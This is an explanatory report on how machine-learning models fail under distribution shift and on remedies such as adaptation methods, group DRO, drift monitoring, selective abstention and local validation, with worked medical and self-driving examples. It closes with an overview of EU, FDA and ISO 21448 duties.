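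Zhao and colleagues saw this when they adapted networks from one collection of handwritten or photographed digits to another with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly, peaked within ten rounds and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. A developer without labels from the new collection would not have known when to stop training.

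Alignment can fail even when class frequencies are the same in both datasets. Suppose sick patients' images are the brighter half at the old hospital, and the darker half at a new hospital where all images are brighter. Labeling every image between the two hospitals' cut-offs as sick would be correct at both. Shifting the two brightness ranges onto each other aligns them perfectly, but the same brightness now means "sick" at one hospital and "healthy" at the other. The error rates at the two hospitals then add up to 100%, whatever rule the network learns.

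### Updating a model during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model after installation, using unlabelled inputs from the new site. Many networks standardise their internal values by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread, both computed from the training data. The simplest method recomputes both from the new site's inputs. If a new camera makes every picture darker, recomputing them can cancel much of the change. Another method, TENT, also adjusts a few parameters to make the model's predictions more confident.

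Both assume that a shift in the averages comes from the equipment, but it can also come from the patients. Suppose one of the model's internal values averages 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. If half the training patients were sick, the overall average is 0.5, and the model flags anyone above it. At a clinic where 10% of patients are sick, the average is 0.1. Recomputing it lowers the cut-off to 0.1, so the model now flags many healthy patients, whose values vary around 0.

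In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods, including alignment and test-time updating, on 560 pairs of old and new data with varying class frequencies. Popular methods often helped when the frequencies stayed about the same, but under the most severe changes nearly all of them did worse than a model with no adaptation.

Two corrections recovered much of the lost accuracy. During adaptation, the researchers balanced the classes in both datasets, using the model's own predictions as labels for the new dataset. Afterwards, they estimated the new class frequencies and adjusted the model's outputs to match. Accuracy often rose by 2 to 10 points when class frequencies had changed a lot, and moved by less than half a point when they had not changed. With these corrections, the two test-time methods, which need little compute, often performed best under the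 most extreme changes.

The estimate needs no labels from the new site. If a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a share π of patients is sick, it flags 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) of all patients. If it flags 13.5%, then π is 10%. But the calculation uses the old sensitivity. If a new scanner has lowered the sensitivity to 60%, the model flags only 10.5% of the same patients, and the estimate of π is 6.5%.

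### Giving rare groups more weight

Sometimes the developer knows which classes or groups matter and has labels for them, but has too few examples of some. Suppose one training image in 100 shows a fracture. To give the two classes equal weight, the developer can resample the data so that each fracture image appears in training 99 times as often as each other image. Alternatively, the developer can use every image equally often and choose a class-weighted loss that counts errors on fractures 99 times as heavily. Both methods are forms of importance weighting in which the developer chooses the target proportions.

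Repeating rare examples or giving them more weight adds no information, since 20 fractures repeated 99 times are still only 20 distinct cases. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found in 2019 that weights changed what a network learned early in training but had less effect as training continued. Once the network fits every training example, all the losses are close to zero, and multiplying them by 99 changes little.

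Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of L(θ, g)

Here θ is the set of model parameters and L(θ, g) is the model's average loss on group g. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training.

Suppose group A makes up 90% of patients and group B 10%, and the only thing to choose is an alarm threshold:

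| Threshold | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Average with equal group weights | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 30% | **6.6%** | 17% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 17% | 7.1% | **11.5%** | 17% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 13% | 12.1% | 12.5% | **13%** |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10% | 19% | 15% | 20% |

Ordinary training gives 0.5, resampling the groups to equal size gives 0.4, and group DRO gives 0.3. At 0.3, the error will not exceed 13% at any clinic, whatever its mix of A and B, provided the error within each group stays the same. At 0.5, it could reach 30%. But if the mix keeps its original proportions, moving from 0.5 to 0.3 nearly doubles the errors, from 66 to 121 per 1,000 patients.

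Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) for neural networks in 2019 and reported that it raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. The gains required early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, because a network that fits its whole training set already has almost no training loss on any group, which leaves group DRO little to reduce.

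The guarantee does not extend to groups that were absent from training. In DomainBed, where the groups were the training domains and the test domain was new, group DRO averaged 65.5%, below ordinary training. Group DRO also has trouble with wrong labels. If a tenth of group B's labels are wrong at random, the group's error looks high however good the model is, and training keeps giving weight to cases that no model could predict.

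### Labelling cases from the new place

Labelled data from the place of use helped more than any of these methods in the studies that allow a comparison. On motor faults, Dong and colleagues' best method scored 78.2%, while a network trained on the new operating conditions scored 99.9%. On wildlife cameras, Teterwak and colleagues got 58.5% with CLIPood and 92.4% when training included the new location. The wildlife comparison probably overstates the benefit, because a random split can put pictures of the same animal in both training and test sets. Still, the results support Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to label a few cartoons.

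Labels cost money, so it helps to choose the cases. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, describe a way to rank driving scenes by rarity. A language model lists what each scene contains, and every item gets a score of about

ln(number of images / number of images containing the item)

If geese appeared in 20 of 200,000 images, they would score 9.2, while cars appearing in 150,000 would score 0.3. A scene's score is the sum of its items' scores, corrected so that scenes don't rank high just because they contain many ordinary objects. The researchers took the top 1.25% of images, about 2,500, and had people narrow them to 1,000 for a test set. Researchers could use the same ranking to decide which images to label for training. Like Waymo's search of its logs, this method misses anything the software fails to detect.

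### Synthetic rare scenes

When no camera has recorded an event, a developer can generate images of it. A simulator can place the rare object in many positions, poses and lighting conditions, with exact labels. In 2020, Sara Beery and colleagues added simulated images of an animal that was rare in their wildlife-camera training data, and errors on that animal fell considerably. Increasing the number and variety of simulated images both helped.

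Training on simulated rare cases helps only to the extent that the network responds to a rendered animal as it would to a real one, so the final test needs real examples, even if there are only a few. The developer should also render ordinary scenes in the same simulator, so that the network does not learn to treat the simulated look as a sign of a rare event. An engineer has to think of a rare case, such as a mounted police officer, before the simulator can produce examples of it.

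### Pathology models after fine-tuning

Pathology networks can be trained without diagnoses on images of the same tissue stained and scanned in several ways. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* used a public collection in which seven scanners had each recorded tissue stained by 13 recipes. Given a patch with one combination of stain and scanner, each network had to find the matching patch among 900 that all shared another combination, so it could not use the stain or scanner to identify the match. The researchers trained only small add-ons, less than 5% of each network's size, and kept two scanners and three stains out of the training.

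The robustness index, which compares the influence of tissue with that of the medical centre, rose for all seven models. The gains ranged from 0.048 for Virchow2, which started at 0.861, to 0.366 for Phikon-v2, which started at 0.470. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers also used the index to decide when to stop training. Results on 38 separate classification tasks are better evidence. The average AUC on those tasks rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

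The method also made the models' probabilities less reliable in four of the seven cases. On one collection of tumour images, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The networks may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their scores, or real biological information, and the experiments cannot show which.

Filiot and colleagues got similar gains with ten models. Their results on the Dutch lymph-node slides are striking because none of those five hospitals had supplied fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the clusters in Phikon-v2's embeddings had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, they depended largely on the presence of cancer rather than on the hospital. But the preprint did not explain the training method, so other laboratories cannot yet check or repeat it.

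### Driving models that forgot

Fine-tuning can also remove knowledge. Developers build driving systems on general vision-language models partly because these models contain knowledge of things that driving data rarely include, such as geese or a ship on a trailer. Training on driving data changes the weights that hold this knowledge, and if the new data contain no geese, the training does not penalise the model for forgetting them.

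Mao and colleagues asked models to describe their 1,000 rare scenes and scored how many important objects each one mentioned. They divided each driving model's score by that of the general model it came from. The published driving models had kept between 30% and 74%. These are the results for one small general model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained in different ways:

| Version | Important objects mentioned | Score on traffic questions |
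|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 28.7 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 23.6 | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| Driving Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 41.0 |

LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains small add-ons. In this study, it protected against forgetting no better than full fine-tuning and made the traffic answers worse, although people often recommend it for that protection. Across six models, LoRA versions kept 43% to 71% of the original score. The researchers' own adapter, which switches between several add-ons depending on the scene, kept 79%.

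The test may exaggerate the loss because it counts what a model mentions, and a model trained on short driving answers may stop mentioning a kerb it can still detect. All the models were also small by late-2026 standards. Even so, a developer who fine-tunes a general model for driving should retest it on rare objects, since a better score on traffic questions is weak evidence of how well it handles them.

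### Does larger training make these methods unnecessary?

One view is that efforts to close the gap will be needed only temporarily, because a large and varied enough training set will already cover every scanner, dialect and kind of weather. Evidence from existing models supports this view. On the DomainBed collections, CLIP scored higher with no further training than after ordinary fine-tuning. Filiot and colleagues note that training on larger and more diverse datasets has made pathology models more robust without any special technique.

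Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested how much CLIP's ability to recognise objects in sketches and paintings depends on having seen such images in training. CLIP's training data contain millions of them, though many researchers had taken its success on them as a sign that it generalises beyond photographs. The team used software to pick out 57 million web images that were almost all photographs and trained a CLIP model on them. This model correctly classified 17.8% of drawings and other artwork, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on 57 million random web images, artwork included. The two models were about equally accurate on photographs. The relative loss on artwork was much the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs did not close the gap.

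Teterwak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sorting test images according to how well CLIP had matched them with their labels before any fine-tuning:

| Training | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Including data from the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

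Poorly matched images score lower partly because they are harder, as the last row shows. But CLIPood scores 6 points below that row on well-matched images and 19 points below it on poorly matched ones. Fine-tuning methods mostly preserve what a model learned in pretraining and add little where it learned nothing.

So scale seems to work largely by adding training data that resembles the data the model will be used on. Both studies used models far smaller than the best of 2026, and the remaining gaps have probably shrunk for anything common on the web. But images from a hospital's new scanner or a car company's crash recordings are mostly not on the web, and a larger crawl will not add them. Scale does reduce how much of this data a model needs. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy on drawings.

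## Limits on use, monitoring and legal duties

When better data and training don't close a gap, developers can avoid using a system in conditions it handles badly, or have it pass uncertain cases to a person. They can also monitor for changes after release and fix problems.

### Operational design domains

An operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, places, times) in which an automated system is approved to work. In 2023, for example, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer Drive Pilot, which lets drivers take their attention off the road, but only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph. Medical devices have "indications for use", which might restrict a model to frontal chest X-rays of adults.

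A limit works only if someone can check it. "No bad weather" is too vague to test, but engineers can test "visibility of at least 200 metres" by trying conditions above and below that distance. A system can enforce limits on time and place with a clock and a map, and Waymo used map changes to keep its cars off roads likely to flood. Limits on fog are harder to enforce because a car that relies on cameras must detect the fog with the same cameras that the fog impairs, and Tesla's warning system often failed at this.

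Limits on use also need a margin, because a driver needs time to take over. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping generally give the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. In ten seconds a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If it meets a fog bank, the software has to drive safely for that distance in conditions outside its domain, so engineers have to test it in those conditions too.

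A safety figure applies only to the conditions it was measured in. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about California's disengagement reports, in which companies listed the times their test cars stopped driving themselves. Suppose two companies run identical cars that disengage once every 20,000 miles on motorways and once every 1,000 miles in cities. A company that does 90% of its driving on motorways will report 1.45 disengagements per 10,000 miles, while one that does 90% in cities will report 9.05 and look about six times worse with the same car. Federal crash reports have a different weakness, because they count crashes but not the miles driven.

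### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

No written domain can list every strange input, so many systems also score how unfamiliar each input is. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes several families of score. The simplest treats a low top probability from the model as a warning. This score can miss unfamiliar inputs because a classifier has to divide 100% among the classes it was trained on. For example, a pneumonia model that receives an X-ray of a foot might assign 98% to either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

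Another family of methods measures how far an input lies from the training data, using the network's internal numbers. Engineers might flag anything farther away than 95% of held-out cases. This can catch the foot X-ray, but it misses differences that those numbers don't capture. It also flags 5% of ordinary cases by design, so a hospital that takes 400 ordinary X-rays a day would have about 20 false alarms to review daily.

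### What abstention costs

A selective predictor answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold and passes every other case to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its precision here is the share of those answers that are correct.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such a system performs when its inputs change. Their classifiers sorted requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wanted. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the assistant's tasks. The researchers used labelled requests to set thresholds meant to keep precision at 90% or higher. When they raised the out-of-scope share to 30%, precision with the old thresholds fell to 75.3%.

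They then reweighted the labelled requests to match the new mix and chose the thresholds again. With the exact proportions, precision recovered to 0.935, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. In practice nobody knows the exact proportions. When a classifier estimated them, the system answered 68.7% of requests with a precision of 0.867, which is below the target. Multiplying these averages gives approximate results per 100 requests:

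| | Exact proportions | Estimated proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 42.5 | 59.6 |
| Wrong answers | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| Passed to a person | 54.5 | 31.3 |

A perfect system would answer 70 requests and hand over the 30 that are out of scope. The stricter version avoids about 6 wrong answers and hands over about 23 more requests, so it is worth using if a wrong answer is worse than about four handovers. That is likely for a diagnosis but not for a request to play a song.

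Guaranteeing precision separately for each group of users takes far more labelled data. Suppose the target is 90% precision and the true error rate is 5%. A developer needs 179 labelled answers for a single group, or 450 for each of 50 groups, to have an 80% chance of proving that the model meets the target. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% limit, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. A hospital may therefore be unable to prove that its model meets the target for every group, even when it does.

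The share of cases a model can still answer under a stricter target also depends on the model. A skin-lesion classifier in the same study could answer every case at a target of 80%, but only 52% of cases at 90%. Someone has to handle the remaining cases, and if this is poorly arranged, healthy people can be sent to distant hospitals, as happened in the Thai eye clinics.

### Drift tests

Abstention deals with one input at a time, while a drift test compares a batch of recent inputs with an older reference batch and raises an alarm if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It might compare patients' ages, the average brightness of images or the model's scores.

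The result of a drift test depends as much on the size of the batch as on the size of the change. Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 31%. Among 1,000 patients, that share varies by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, so the test will usually miss the change. Among 100,000 patients, it varies by about 0.14 points, so the test will almost certainly raise an alarm, although a change this small would hardly affect accuracy. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that measures of drift correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

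### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers often can't tell right away whether accuracy has fallen, because the correct answers arrive late. A bank, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaulted. Several methods estimate accuracy in the meantime. If the probabilities a model assigns to its answers are reliable, their average estimates its accuracy. For example, if 1,000 answers have an average probability of 92%, about 920 should be correct. Another method, importance weighting, estimates accuracy from old labelled cases by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that have become more common.

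Nguyen and colleagues use a less obvious signal to detect harmful changes. Their method, CALD, monitors models that make predictions from tables of data, and it works as follows:

1. Take a small set of familiar cases with known answers, and a batch of new cases without answers.
2. Briefly retrain the last part of the model to stay correct on the known cases while contradicting its own earlier predictions on the new ones.
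3. Record the loss on the known cases, then restore the original model.
4. Compare that loss with the losses from many batches known to be familiar, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low.

If the new batch is familiar, the model cannot easily contradict itself on the new cases without also getting the known ones wrong, so the loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can contradict itself on the new cases and still get the known ones right, so the loss falls.

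The chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen rate and K is the number of familiar batches. With α at 5% and 99 batches, the limit is 6%, or about three false alarms a year from weekly checks. This limit holds only if engineers fix all the settings in advance, which the researchers did not do in their main comparison.

Across 14 datasets, CALD did at least as well as 15 other methods on harmful changes and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. The theory behind it is weaker, because the proof that the loss will fall covers only extreme changes and depends on a condition that did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where the researchers estimated it.

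### Changes that only fresh labels reveal

Every method described so far uses only the inputs, the model's outputs and old labels, so none of them can detect concept shift when the mix of inputs stays the same.

Suppose a model flags 100 of every 1,000 X-rays for bacterial pneumonia, and 90 of those flags are correct. Then bacterial cases become rarer, and a virus spreads that causes the same shadows on the lungs. The images look the same as before, so the model gives the same scores with the same confidence, but only 60 of the 100 flags are now correct. A drift test compares two samples from the same distribution, so it raises an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate. The importance weights q(x)/p(x) all equal 1, so reweighting changes nothing. Only new diagnoses from another source, such as laboratory tests, can reveal the change.

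Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of their classifiers' confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored precision to 0.913, but coverage fell to 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed the test and the system stopped answering.

They also ran a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time, probably because it had so few labels. Five per cent of 2,000 requests is 100 labels. If the normal error rate is 5%, those labels contain about five errors, give or take two, and the shift adds only two or three.

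An engineer needs to label about 540 randomly chosen requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% in a single test. If 5% of requests are labelled, the system handles about 10,800 requests while those labels are collected and makes about 270 extra errors. Labelling a larger share of requests shortens the delay and may be worth the money where errors are dangerous.

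### A change in the population or a fault in the pipeline

Engineers also can't tell from an alarm what to repair. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops one week, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software that joins the table of users to the table of listening events may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, and subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

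The researchers simulated both and compared three ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. One assumed that nothing had changed. Importance weighting assumed that the population had changed. Optimal transport, which pairs each new record with an old one and borrows its label, assumed that only the recording had changed. These were the average errors in the estimated F1 score:

| What changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
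|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption is right and does harm otherwise. When both changes occurred, the engineers would have done better to keep the old figure.

The inputs alone cannot show which change occurred, but records of how the software produced them often can. A pipeline can log whether each join succeeded, how old each summary is and which software version calculated it. A hospital can keep similar records for its image files. If average brightness jumps and every affected image comes from one machine that was updated that morning, a fault is much more likely than a sudden change in the patients.

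Once engineers know the fault, they can estimate how much it harms the model's performance. Leest and colleagues reproduce the fault in old labelled data, for example by deleting the ages of 60% of customers, and reweight those data to match the current population using only variables that the fault did not affect. Running the model on the result estimates its current performance. Running it again without the fault estimates how much a repair would improve performance. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the fault and the population change separately generally improved both estimates. The main tests assumed that engineers had already identified every fault, which is often harder than estimating the effects.

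### Local validation, staged release and repairs

A hospital can avoid some of these surprises by testing a model on its own patients before using it. The number of patients it needs depends mostly on how common the disease is. With 100 sick patients and a measured sensitivity of 90%, the true figure probably lies between about 84% and 96%. If the disease affects 1% of patients, the hospital would have to follow about 10,000 new patients to find 100 cases. It is quicker to search past records for confirmed cases and sample healthy patients separately, though the records leave out cases that doctors missed.

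The next step can be a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but staff do not see its answers. This covers the local machines, software and delays, which a test on stored images leaves out. A staged release then gives the model to one ward, or a small share of users, before everyone else. It limits the damage from common faults but seldom reveals rare ones. After 500 cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 0.6%, by the rule of three.

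Testing whether a repair worked requires the same arithmetic. Suppose a car mishandled 10 of 5,000 encounters with school buses, or 0.2%. If it handles the next 500 correctly after an update, the update may still have made no difference, because an unimproved car would have a 37% chance of the same result. About 1,500 encounters without a failure would reduce that chance to 5%. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo's school-bus fix because they don't have the counts of encounters and failures.

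Engineers should also rerun the cases that worked before, since a repair can break something else. Models that adapt to changing data need these checks too. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of one tabular model that its developers had trained to handle drift. It did measurably worse on three of the 14 datasets, and every shift that had been harmful before was still harmful.

### What the EU AI Act requires of data

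The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties on training data. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The European Commission's current text of *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

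These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 10 does not apply to them directly.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption fits poorly with how domain gaps arise, because a hospital's scanners and patients can change a great deal while its software's design stays the same.

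The Act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring by 2 September 2027. But Article 10 does not quantify "sufficiently representative" or limit how much error rates may differ between groups. Technical standards were supposed to supply these details. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published one harmonised standard so far, on quality management. A developer preparing for 2027 therefore still has to guess how much data will be enough, and from how many hospitals.

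### What the US regulator asks of medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on AI devices, which recommends that companies test them on patients who represent the intended population, use data from several sites, and report results for relevant subgroups. *AI as health care*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the FDA also increasingly expects companies to monitor their devices for drift. But draft guidance is not binding, and the FDA placed its completion on the lower-priority of its two lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

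The rules on updates are more developed. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe future changes when it first applies, and the tests each change must pass. For example, it might plan to retrain its model on images from new scanners and release the new version only if sensitivity stays above a stated level on each scanner. Fox explains in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance* that the company can then make the agreed changes without a new application. This removes a reason to keep using an outdated model, but it covers only changes the company foresaw.

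The largest gap comes after approval. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central way to track how they perform in use. The agency has commissioned a monitoring system, which will need new diagnoses as well as records of inputs and outputs to detect concept shift.

### ISO 21448 and unknown hazards

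A car can be dangerous even when all its parts work as intended. For example, low sun may hide a traffic light from the car's camera. Ordinary safety standards for car electronics deal with faulty parts, so the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 in 2022 to cover hazards that come from the limits of a correctly working system or from foreseeable misuse.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazards, engineers look for the conditions that trigger them, then improve the system or narrow its operational design domain and test the result. They search for unknown hazards through long road tests, varied simulations and reports from cars in use, and then treat each one they find as a known hazard. The work is finished when the developer can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably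 low.

ISO 21448 sets no universal figure for acceptable risk. The developer has to choose a target and justify it, and showing that a system meets a strict target takes a lot of testing. By the rule of three, showing that dangerous events occur less than once per million hours would take about three million hours of operation without one.

### Should the duties be stricter?

Opponents of stricter duties argue that the existing ones are already excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, contends that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed this problem without fixing it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Delay does harm patients.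 In the Thai trial, Google's model found more sight-threatening disease than the specialists did, so keeping it out of clinics until it had been tested on every camera and patient group would have left some people to go blind.

The argument for stricter duties is that little testing happens without them, as the late scrutiny of Epic's sepsis model and the many medical studies without external validation suggest. Buyers have difficulty demanding better testing because the company holds the training data and a single hospital sees few rare cases. Errors harm patients, who usually do not know that a model was involved.

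A duty to measure and publish seems easier to defend than a fixed minimum score. Regulators could require companies to state which sites, machines and groups their test data came from, give the error rates for each, and label a random sample of cases after release. Nobody would first have to agree on what "sufficiently representative" means, and a hospital could see whether its own patients resemble the tested ones. The objection is cost, since reliable error rates for small groups require hundreds or thousands of labelled cases. Regulators could reduce that cost by letting companies pool results from many hospitals. They would also need to require the number of cases along with the number of errors, or the published figures would be as hard to compare as California's disengagement reports.
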